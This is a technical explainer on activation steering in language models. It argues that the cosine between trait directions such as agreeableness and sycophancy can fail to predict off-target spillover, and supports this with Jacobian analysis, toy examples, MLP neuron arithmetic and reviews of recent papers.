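# Why the Cosine Between Two Trait Directions Can Fail to Predict Spillover in a Language Model

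## Trait vectors, steering and the cosine test

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model produces a reply, an operator adds a fixed list of numbers, called a trait direction or steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Depending on the list, the reply becomes more flattering, more anxious or more careless. Steering toward one trait often changes others as well. For example, a model steered toward agreeableness may also become more sycophantic. A change in a trait other than the one steered or trained is called spillover, or an off-target effect. A common shortcut for predicting spillover before steering is to measure the angle between the two traits' directions. The shortcut predicts no spillover if the directions are at right angles, but researchers disagree about how far to trust that prediction.

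### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that appears often in this literature, has 28 layers, and the larger Qwen 3 32B has 64. A model uses the final vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

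The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the stream at layer 20 is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An Alignment Forum post, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, describes the stream as both a running total and a communication channel. Components read from it by linear projection, which takes weighted sums of its numbers, and add their output to it through another linear map. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that the models write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them out.

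Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens to the stream, weighted by relevance. This is how the vector for a pronoun can pick up information about the person it refers to.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) in each layer works on one position at a time. It computes several thousand weighted sums of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to each that roughly preserves large positive values and suppresses negative ones, and adds a combination of the results back to the stream. Because of the nonlinearity, the MLP's response to two simultaneous changes need not equal the sum of its responses to each alone.

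Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before it enters an attention head or an MLP, so each part of the stream arrives scaled relative to the size of the whole.

### Extracting a direction

A trait direction is usually computed as a difference of means. Chen and colleagues automated this in 2025 with a pipeline that needs only a trait's name and description, and they called the resulting directions persona vectors. Their work, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes in plain language, focused on evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate, with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

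Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, reused the pipeline for the Big Five personality dimensions and set out its steps. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions to the model), one prompt in each pair eliciting the trait and the other suppressing it. It also writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, and a scoring rubric. Half the questions serve for extraction and half for later testing. The model under study answers the extraction questions under both kinds of prompt while the researchers record its residual stream. What remains is a subtraction, which Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ as

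$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x).$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of response $x$. $D_t^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, and $D_t^-$ is the set of responses that do not.

Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of the effect of topic and grammar. Any consistent difference between the sets remains. For example, if the prompts that ask for agreeableness also produce longer replies, the agreeableness vector partly represents reply length.

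The method also needs a model that will show the trait when asked. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused to reply when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had an empty $D_t^+$ and nothing to average.

### Steering and scoring

To steer, the researcher adds the vector back while the model writes:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the dose, and $\ell$ is the injection layer. A positive dose pushes the model toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away. Every layer after $\ell$ computes from the altered residual stream.

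Papers use different conventions for the length of $v$, so their doses are not comparable. Feng and colleagues add the difference of means without normalizing it, with doses between −1 and 2. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) scale every vector to length one, and then need a dose of 2,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only 200 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller.

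Steering can raise a trait's score, but the size of the effect depends on the trait, the dose and the layer. On a scale from 0 to 100, Feng and colleagues' "outgoing" vector raised the model's score from 45 without steering to 85 at a dose of 1 and 98 at a dose of 2. Their "self-interested" vector raised its own trait only from 8 to 21, which they attribute to safety training. "Calm" already scored 96 without steering, so its score could hardly rise, however much steering changed the activations behind it. The same ceiling can hide spillover onto a trait. At a fixed dose of 1, the average score over ten traits in Qwen2.5-7B was 53 with injection at layer 10, 71 at layer 20 and 57 at layer 25.

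Large doses damage the text. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the same kind of extraction to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate doses and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout as the dose increased.

The scores usually come from another language model, the judge, which receives the question, the reply and the rubric and rates how strongly the reply shows the trait. In Bas and Novak's fairly typical set-up, the judge is GPT-4.1 and answers with a single token. They turn the probabilities it assigns to the possible numbers into one score out of 100, and discard the item if less than a quarter of the probability falls on numbers.

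A judge's reliability depends on the trait. Feng and colleagues gave 200 responses to three human experts who could not see the doses, and the judge's ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.91 across the ten traits. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found weaker agreement on a wider range of behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. One author rated 15 behaviours by correcting machine-drafted ratings without seeing the judge's scores, and rank agreement with the judge reached the preset bar of 0.70 on only four. Two judge models from different families agreed with each other at 0.93, so agreement between judges is probably weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

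For their main measure, Kelkar and colleagues give the model a question with two possible answers, one of which matches the opinion the user has just stated. They then compare the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, rather than using the judge.

### The inference from cosine to spillover

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

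$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}.$$

The cosine between two trait directions at the same layer measures their geometric overlap. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. In the 3,584-dimensional residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, their cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.15 between two trait directions is therefore a small overlap, but far larger than chance would produce.

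Suppose an operator adds $\alpha v_i$ at the injection layer. The component of the stream along trait $j$'s direction changes by

$$\alpha \, \lVert v_i \rVert \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

If the cosine is zero, the component along $v_j$ does not change at the injection layer, by simple arithmetic. The cosine test rests on a further inference, that a low cosine at this layer means little spillover in the finished reply. Whether that inference holds depends on what the remaining layers do with the added vector and on whether they detect trait $j$ along $v_j$.

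The test is appealing because it takes little compute. Once the vectors exist, comparing 67 behaviours takes 2,211 cosines, which a laptop can calculate immediately, without any steered text. Ong and colleagues measured the spillover among 67 behaviours directly, which took about 128,000 steered generations per model, each scored on every behaviour. Based on the compute use they report, that comes to roughly 200 GPU-hours for one model.

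Ong and colleagues describe cosine checks as common practice, especially for judging whether a steering vector might weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. The checks are at least as common in work on personality. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) uses pairwise cosines to test the hypothesis that non-orthogonal trait vectors interfere when summed. Its training method lowers those cosines, which it treats as evidence that the vectors will combine well, alongside measurements of trait scores and fluency. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), found that forcing all trait directions to be orthogonal made steering much weaker, so they orthogonalised only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. This in effect treats any smaller overlap as tolerable. Feng and colleagues use cosines to check that their vectors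 "represent independent personality dimensions", though they also ran an intervention.

### Overlap, co-occurrence and causation

Work on trait vectors tends to run together three questions that need different evidence.

The cosine between two trait directions measures their overlap at one layer, and that overlap can change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering several attributes at once, found that the same pair of attributes could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

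A judge could determine whether the traits occur together in ordinary text by scoring a few thousand unsteered replies, with no access to activations. Co-occurrence may well shape the vectors. Feng and colleagues found a positive cosine between "nervous" and "careless" and suggested that the model had learned from text in which anxiety accompanies lapses of attention. That explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

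Only an intervention can show whether changing one trait changes another. The change in trait $j$ per unit of intervention on trait $i$ is the causal coupling from $i$ to $j$, and it may differ from the coupling from $j$ to $i$. Feng and colleagues measured one such coupling by holding the "outgoing" dose at 1 and sweeping the "compassionate" dose from −1 to 2. At layer 20 the agreeableness score rose by 13 points and the extraversion score by 2. They took this to show that the persona vectors are causally independent. The result is decent evidence for one of the ninety ordered pairs that ten vectors allow, though agreeableness started at 85 and had little room to rise over the range tested.

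Kelkar and colleagues found that steering with a vector can change a trait even when the vector has a low cosine with that trait's own vector. They used vectors for the roles of Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any data on sycophancy. At the injection layer, these vectors had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with a purpose-built sycophancy vector. Although the cosine test would predict little effect on sycophancy, steering toward the three roles reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer by, on average, 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen.

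The Gemma figure is more trustworthy because random vectors of the same length hardly changed sycophancy there. On Qwen they also reduced it, so part of the Qwen effect may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The roles' cosines with the sycophancy vector on Gemma were zero or slightly positive, which would predict, if anything, a small rise in sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues also caution that a low cosine does not show that two vectors act through separate mechanisms later in the model.

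How often behaviours occur together in ordinary text is no safer a guide to how steering one will affect the others. When Ong and colleagues steered 67 behaviours one at a time, a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. When they scored the same behaviours in unsteered replies from the same models, the strongest pattern accounted for only 8.6 to 10% of the variance. Correlations from ordinary text would therefore have revealed little about how strongly steering links these behaviours.

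## What one layer's cosine leaves out

After an operator adds a steering vector at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, the model runs about fifteen more layers before it picks the next token. Spillover depends on what those layers do, but the cosine between two trait directions at layer 13 does not, so the cosine can fail to predict spillover.

### The first-order effect of one trait on another

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the injection layer, and let $F(h)$ be the resulting activation at the readout layer, where a researcher measures the effect. The layers in between compute $F$, which we call the downstream map.

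Suppose that trait $j$ corresponds to a weighted sum of the entries of the readout-layer activation $F(h)$, $s_j = r_j^\top F(h)$. The weight vector $r_j$ is the trait's read direction. It can come from a probe, a linear classifier that a researcher fits to detect the trait, or it can be the direction that some later component of the model responds to.

Steering trait $i$ replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v_i$. For a small dose,

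$$F(h + \alpha v_i) \approx F(h) + \alpha J v_i,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $h$. Each entry of this matrix is the rate at which one number in the readout activation changes as one number in the injection-layer activation changes. Multiplying both sides by $r_j^\top$ gives the change in trait $j$:

$$\Delta s_j \approx \alpha \, r_j^\top J v_i.$$

Per unit of dose, the first-order estimate of the causal coupling from trait $i$ to trait $j$ is $r_j^\top J v_i$. Here $v_i$ is what the operator adds, $J$ turns it into the resulting change at the readout layer, and $r_j$ picks out the part of that change that counts as trait $j$. Setting $i = j$ gives the on-target effect. Ong and colleagues base a forecast on the same expression, replacing $J$ with a matrix fitted to unsteered text.

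The approximation holds only for small doses, because its error grows with the square of $\alpha$. It also describes a single pass through the model, whereas a judge scores a whole reply. Over a few hundred tokens, a small shift in the activations can build up or die out.

### When the formula reduces to the cosine

The expression $r_j^\top J v_i$ equals $g_j \cdot v_i$, where $g_j = J^\top r_j$ is the gradient of trait $j$'s score at the injection layer, the direction in which a small push raises that score fastest. To first order, then, the effect of steering trait $i$ on trait $j$ is the dot product of $v_i$ and $g_j$ at the injection layer. The cosine test uses $v_j$ in place of $g_j$.

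The substitution is exact if $J^\top r_j = c \, v_j$ for every trait $j$, with the same positive constant $c$. With steering vectors of length one, the formula then becomes

$$\Delta s_j \approx \alpha \, c \, \cos(v_i, v_j).$$

The condition is also necessary if the cosine is to be right for every vector an operator might add, because $g_j - c\,v_j$ must then be orthogonal to every vector, including itself, and only the zero vector is. For a fixed set of ten traits, $g_j - c\,v_j$ only has to be orthogonal to the ten steering vectors, so the cosine can work for those traits and fail when someone adds an eleventh.

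Without the constant $c_j$, cosines are not comparable between traits. Suppose $g_j = c_j v_j$, with $c_j = 1$ for agreeableness and $c_j = 5$ for sycophancy, and their cosine is 0.1. Steering agreeableness then moves sycophancy by 0.5 per unit of dose, while steering sycophancy moves agreeableness by only 0.1. The cosine still gives the right sign, and a cosine of zero still means no spillover, but here it understates the effect on sycophancy by a factor of five. Dividing each trait's change by the change its own vector produces would remove $c_j$ and recover the cosine.

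The whole condition holds in one simple case. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so $J$ is the identity matrix plus the response of the intervening layers to the added vector. If that response is negligible, and the model detects each trait along the same direction that writes it, then $g_j = v_j$ and the cosine test is exact. Relying on the test means assuming that the model is close to this case.

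If later layers only rotate the activations, the cosine still predicts spillover, provided the read directions rotate too. If $J$ is a rotation and the readout layer detects trait $j$ along $J v_j$, then $g_j = J^\top J v_j = v_j$. The cosine can fail when later layers stretch some directions more than others, or when the model detects trait $j$ along a direction other than $J v_j$.

*ORBIT* found that overlap changes between layers, which suggests that directions do not pass through unchanged. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied steering vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning, one for each layer. It compared the shift that an early vector caused at each later layer with the vector trained for that layer. The cosine between the two dropped rapidly with distance until they were nearly orthogonal. These vectors concern reasoning rather than character, and separate training runs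 may have found different solutions at different layers. Still, a direction that produces an effect at one layer seems to poorly predict the direction that produces the same effect several layers later.

### Two examples in two dimensions

Imagine a residual stream with only two numbers, and let $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1)$. Trait 1's score is then the first number at the readout layer and trait 2's score is the second. Take

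$$v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is 0. Multiplying out,

$$J v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Steering trait 1 at a dose of 1 raises trait 1 by 1 and trait 2 by 0.8. Steering trait 2 at the same dose raises trait 2 by 1 and leaves trait 1 unchanged. The entry 0.8 could represent a component in a later layer that responds to the agreeableness direction and writes into the sycophancy direction, with no component that does the reverse. The gradient $g_1 = (1, 0)$ matches $v_1$, but $g_2 = (0.8, 1)$ does not match $v_2$, and this second mismatch is why steering trait 1 also raises trait 2.

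Now keep the read directions and take

$$v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}, \quad J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine is 0.6, which in a real model would count as a large overlap. But

$$J v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 - 0.6\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

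so each vector moves its own trait by 1 and the other by nothing. This $J$ is the inverse of the matrix whose columns are $v_1$ and $v_2$. A matrix that does the same job exists for any set of linearly independent vectors, however close together they point, so a high cosine at the injection layer never rules out a clean separation later on. A model that had learned to tell apart two traits that often occur together would need something of the kind.

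Both examples use a purely linear downstream map, with no activation function, normalisation step or threshold, yet they give spillover at a cosine of 0 and none at 0.6. The cosine test can therefore fail even when steering is too weak to push the model out of its linear range.

### Prompt, dose and other traits

Real layers are nonlinear, so $J$ depends on the activation, which depends on the prompt. If the map were linear, $J$ would be the same for every prompt, spillover would be proportional to the dose, and the effect of steering two traits at once would be the sum of their separate effects.

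*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) runs into this problem when converting fine-tuned weight updates into steering vectors. It differentiates a hidden layer's activation with respect to the strength of each update. This gives a vector to add to the residual stream, but the vector changes with the prompt. The paper therefore uses the average over a sample of prompts, which is the single vector with the smallest mean squared error. This error is at most $L^2 Q^2 / 2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and $Q$ bounds how fast the derivative changes with the activation.

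The same argument applies to $J v_i$. If the downstream map is linear, $J v_i$ is the same on every prompt, so averaging loses nothing. When the map is strongly curved, though, the average may not describe any single prompt. Suppose the 0.8 in the first example were $+0.8$ on half the prompts and $-0.8$ on the other half. The average coupling would be zero, although trait 2 moved on every prompt. Published spillover figures are usually averages over prompts; Ong and colleagues average over as many as 96 for each pair of behaviours.

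Raising the dose or steering a third trait at the same time has a similar effect to changing the prompt, because it moves the activation away from the point at which $J$ was accurate. How much these changes matter depends on the size of the second-order terms.

### Why symmetric measures fail on some pairs

If steering trait 1 raises trait 2 but steering trait 2 lowers trait 1, the sign of the cosine between their directions can match at most one of these effects, because the cosine is the same in either order. Ong and colleagues point out that this holds for any measure with $f(v_i, v_j) = f(v_j, v_i)$.

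A small rotation produces such a pair. With $v_1 = (1,0)$, $v_2 = (0,1)$ and the same read directions as before, let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Steering trait 1 raises trait 2 by 0.5, and steering trait 2 lowers trait 1 by 0.5. The vectors are orthogonal at the injection layer and still orthogonal at the readout layer, where the dot product of $J v_1$ and $J v_2$ is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. Checking the angle again at the readout layer therefore would not predict the spillover, and neither would any other symmetric comparison built from $J$.

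If the coupling from trait $i$ to trait $j$ and the coupling from $j$ to $i$ have opposite signs, then to first order the model detects at least one of the two traits along a direction other than the one in which its vector arrives at the readout layer. If the model detected both traits along their arrival directions, so that $r_i = J v_i$ and $r_j = J v_j$, both couplings would equal $v_j^\top J^\top J v_i$ and so have the same sign.

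Such pairs occur in real models. On Gemma 3 4B, Ong and colleagues found that steering toward thoroughness increases disclosure of uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes replies less thorough. They accepted a vector only if it moved its own behaviour in the intended direction, so this pattern shouldn't come from a vector that points the wrong way.

The argument is weaker when the two effects have the same sign but different sizes, because a difference in size can come from the units of the dose or from a judge that uses more of its scale for one trait than for the other. If pairs with opposite signs were rare, a symmetric measure could still be good enough for most purposes.

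### Write directions and read directions

This argument depends on the difference between the direction that writes a trait into the residual stream and the direction the model uses to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes this distinction precise. It treats an activation as a sum of features, $\sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its representation vector. Each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$, and the model can access the feature linearly if $b_i \cdot \sum_k z_k a_k$ is close to $z_i$.

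The probe $b_j$ for feature $j$ responds to feature $i$, whose representation vector is $a_i$, by an amount $b_j \cdot a_i$. That product has to be small, but the cosine test compares $a_i$ with $a_j$, because a difference of means estimates something like $a_i$. In one illustration, a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature have overlapping representation vectors, but each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's vector, so both features can be read exactly. The second two-dimensional example works the same way, with probes $g_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1.25)$.

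How far apart can a feature's two directions be? Almost at right angles, according to one of their theorems. Suppose there are $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, and a number of dimensions of the order of $k^2 \log m$. For any small $\delta$, the theorem guarantees a set of vectors with which the probes recover every feature accurately, and yet

- the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its own probe is at most about $\delta$;
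- the cosine between the representation vectors of any two features is at least about $1 - \delta$, and likewise for their probes.

The construction starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m, a^*, b^*$ and defines the representation vectors as $a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*$ and the probes as $b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*$. The shared terms $\lambda a^*$ and $\lambda b^*$ contribute little to the probe readings because they are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every $c_i$. So $b_j \cdot a_i \approx c_j \cdot c_i$, which is about 1 for $i = j$ and about 0 otherwise. For $\delta = 0.01$, $\lambda \approx 10$, and any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine test would predict nearly total spillover, but the features have almost no effect on each other's readings.

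Vectors like these have to be long, about 10 units in this case. Since $b_i \cdot a_i$ must be close to 1, the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is about $1 / (\lVert a_i \rVert \lVert b_i \rVert)$, which is small only if the lengths are large. Garg and colleagues prove that if no vector is longer than $\gamma$ and the probes are accurate to within $\epsilon$, the cosine is at least $(1 - \epsilon)/\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 1$ and perfect accuracy, each feature's two directions coincide and different features are orthogonal, as the cosine test assumes.

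That protection weakens quickly as the limit on length rises. For perfect accuracy, the bound on the cosine between two features' representation vectors is $\sqrt{1 - 1/\gamma^4}$, which is 0.56 at $\gamma = 1.1$ and 0.90 at $\gamma = 1.5$.

The theorem shows what is possible, but trained models need not resemble its construction. Still, there are reasons to expect some gap between reading and writing. Garg and colleagues mention sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which in practice use different weights to detect a feature and to write it back. Elementary statistics gives another reason. The best linear classifier for two groups with the same covariance $\Sigma$ weights the activation by $\Sigma^{-1} v$, where $v$ is the difference of means, and so discounts directions along which activations vary for unrelated reasons.

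*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) defends the opposite view, that interventions "inevitably spill over" when feature directions are not orthogonal. It proves an upper bound on the gap between the output an ideal, isolated intervention would produce and the model's actual output. The part of the bound that comes from the intervention is proportional to the mean squared cosine between features. This does not establish that spillover is inevitable, because an upper bound limits spillover when overlap is low but does not show that high overlap must cause any. The theorem also assumes that the model decodes each feature with the same vector that writes it, so it does not cover cases where the two vectors differ.

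Their experiment is more persuasive. They fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder in the middle of Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlap between features, then fine-tuned the language model around it. They swapped the feature for one male first name for another in 3,960 cases built from school mathematics problems. The new name appeared in the answer about 74.9% of the time under the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, with similar accuracy on the mathematics. Two measures of collateral change, one for the wording of the reply and one for the features active during it, improved only slightly under the strongest penalty and were worse under the two weaker penalties than with none. Reducing overlap probably helps when the model has been fine-tuned around the new directions, but an ordinary model has not been adapted to a steering vector extracted from it.

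Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, explains that orthogonal directions produce no cross-talk when a linear readout uses those same directions, but warns that this does not make two concepts causally independent inside the model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in their study of refusal, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They proposed a stricter notion, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leaves the other unaffected.

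### Different vectors, same behaviour

In the first-order formula, trait $i$'s score depends on the steering vector $v$ only through $g_i \cdot v$. Any vector orthogonal to $g_i$ can therefore be added to $v_i$ without changing the effect on trait $i$, and in a 3,584-dimensional stream those orthogonal vectors span 3,583 dimensions. This means many steering vectors have the same effect on trait $i$ but different cosines with another trait's vector.

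Suppose the two-dimensional stream gains a third number that affects neither trait, while the first two pass through unchanged. With $v_1 = (1, 0, t)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1, t)$, there is no spillover for any $t$, but the cosine is $t^2/(1 + t^2)$, which is 0.5 at $t = 1$ and 0.9 at $t = 3$. Orthogonal vectors can also produce spillover. The vectors $(1, 0.8, 1)$ and $(0, 1, -0.8)$ are exactly orthogonal, but steering with the first moves trait 2 by 0.8. Orthogonalisation can therefore reduce a cosine to zero by changing a component that affects neither trait.

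*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a stronger claim, about the model's whole output and not just one trait. In the paper, $J$ is the Jacobian from the injection layer to the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of every possible next token. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect on every logit, and no behavioural test at small doses could distinguish them. The algebra is right, but $J$ changes with the prompt, so $v$ and $v + v_0$ are equivalent across prompts only if $v_0$ satisfies the equation for every prompt's Jacobian, which the proof assumes without justification.

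They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, injected it at the middle layer, and scored the output with pre-trained classifiers. They compared steering conditions using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

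- Adding a random orthogonal vector of length one to $v$ changed the scores by an average $d$ of about 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, over ten random vectors and 100 prompts.
- With 50 random orthogonal vectors per trait, the average $d$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.29.
- Replacing $v$ with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most, gave a vector whose cosine with $v$ ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 depending on the trait and model. The two vectors' effects differed by less than 0.27 in every case.

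The last result may be the strongest evidence against the cosine, but a small $d$ between two steered outputs could also mean that neither vector moved the score much. In the most extreme case, sentiment on Llama, the two vectors have a cosine of −0.54. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could as easily have been 0.54.

The random vectors in the main test have length one, while $v$ is an unscaled difference of means, so the test hardly perturbs $v$ if $v$ is much longer. When Venkatesh and Kurapath instead added an orthogonal vector as long as $v$, the logits moved 85 to 105% as far as they had under steering on Qwen and 54 to 84% as far on Llama, whereas a vector with $J v_0 = 0$ would not have moved them.

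They still count this as evidence of equivalence, because replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further. But the difference between two orthogonal vectors of equal length is about 1.4 times as long as either one, so a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71 between the two shifts. On Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. On Llama it was lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, so their interpretation remains possible there.

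In a further test with prompts of different topics and genres, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, although noise should widen the spread of scores and so make $d$ smaller. The paper also estimates the null space of $J$ from the directions in which activations vary little across 200 prompts, and acknowledges that it has not verified that the two coincide.

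Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) gives stronger support for the more limited claim. He extracted steering vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat from 36 multiple-choice datasets on assistant behaviour and personality, using seven kinds of prompt for each. For the same behaviour, different prompts produced vectors that pointed in distinctly different directions but performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. He measured only the behaviour each vector was meant to change, so two vectors that performed equally well on his test could still differ in their side effects.

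Vectors are also not always interchangeable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained two new vectors constrained to be orthogonal to the original vector, and neither matched the original's performance.

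## How MLP layers couple and separate trait directions

The Jacobian $J$ combines the effects of every layer between injection and readout. Much of the coupling it describes could come from the MLPs, because an MLP neuron can respond to one direction in the residual stream and write its output along another.

### The first-order effect through one layer

Each weighted sum that an MLP computes belongs to one neuron, and the layer's output is a sum over neurons:

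$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_k u_k \, f(w_k \cdot x + b_k).$$

Here $w_k$ holds neuron $k$'s input weights, $b_k$ is its constant bias, $f$ is the nonlinear function and $u_k$ is the vector the neuron writes along. The input $x$ is the stream after layer normalisation, whose scale we treat as fixed. The simplest choice of $f$ is ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU neuron writes nothing unless $w_k \cdot x$ exceeds its threshold, $-b_k$.

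Write $z_k$ for $w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Adding $\alpha v_i$ changes $z_k$ by $\alpha \, w_k \cdot v_i$, and for a small dose the neuron's output changes by the slope $f'(z_k)$ times that. After this layer, the score on trait $j$ has changed by

$$\Delta s_j \approx \alpha \Big[ r_j \cdot v_i + \sum_k (r_j \cdot u_k)\, f'(z_k)\, (w_k \cdot v_i) \Big].$$

The term $r_j \cdot v_i$ is the part of the steering vector's effect that the residual stream carries directly, and the only part that the cosine between $v_i$ and $v_j$ could capture. Each neuron adds a product of three numbers: how strongly it responds to $v_i$, the slope of $f$ at its current input, and how far its output points along $r_j$. None of these depends on the angle between the two trait directions.

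A single active ReLU neuron can produce either of the first two matrices in the two-dimensional examples above. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 0.8)$, steering trait 1 raises trait 2 by 0.8 although the directions are orthogonal. With $w = (0, 1)$ and $u = (-0.75, 0.25)$, the neuron separates two directions whose cosine is 0.6. Both effects require the neuron to be active. If a prompt leaves the first neuron below its threshold, the slope is zero, $J$ is the identity and the cosine test is exact.

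### The interaction between two directions

Suppose the stream receives $\alpha v_1$ and $\beta v_2$ together. Expanding $f$ to second order gives a term in the square of $\alpha \, w_k \cdot v_1 + \beta \, w_k \cdot v_2$, and the cross product in that square is an effect that neither vector has alone. For a trait with read direction $r$, it comes to

$$\alpha \beta \sum_k (r \cdot u_k)\, f''(z_k)\, (w_k \cdot v_1)(w_k \cdot v_2).$$

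The second vector can come from the prompt instead of an operator. If the prompt has already added some of trait 2 to the residual stream, this term describes how that changes the effect of steering trait 1.

The sum can be large even when $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0$, because each term depends on $w_k \cdot v_1$ and $w_k \cdot v_2$, not on $v_1 \cdot v_2$. For example, a neuron with $w = (1, 1)$ responds equally to the orthogonal vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The sum equals $v_1^\top M v_2$ with $M = \sum_k (r \cdot u_k) f''(z_k)\, w_k w_k^\top$, and it vanishes for every orthogonal pair only if $M$ is a multiple of the identity. There is no obvious reason for a trained network's $M$ to have this form. However, the contributions from thousands of neurons have both signs, so they may largely cancel, and algebra alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

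The size of the term also depends on where each neuron's input is relative to its threshold. For ReLU, $f''$ is zero except at the threshold, so two directions interact only when the doses move a neuron's input across it. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that most language models use, are most curved at or near $z = 0$, where $f''$ is about 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. Their curvature fades within a few units on either side.

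### Two threshold examples

A ReLU neuron with $w = (1, 1)$ and a threshold of 1.5 outputs $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. If the stream starts at $(0, 0)$, adding either $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$ alone gives an output of 0, but adding both gives 0.5.

Suppose the neuron writes along trait 2's read direction, $(0, 1)$. Steering trait 1 at a dose of 1 then has no effect on trait 2 when the prompt doesn't elicit trait 2. When the prompt has already raised trait 2 to 1, the same dose raises it to 1.5. If trait 1 were agreeableness and trait 2 sycophancy, steering might change nothing on plain factual questions and increase sycophancy only when the user had already elicited some by stating an opinion. An evaluation that used only factual questions would find no spillover. If one prompt in ten raised sycophancy to 1, the average spillover would be 0.05, small enough to overlook.

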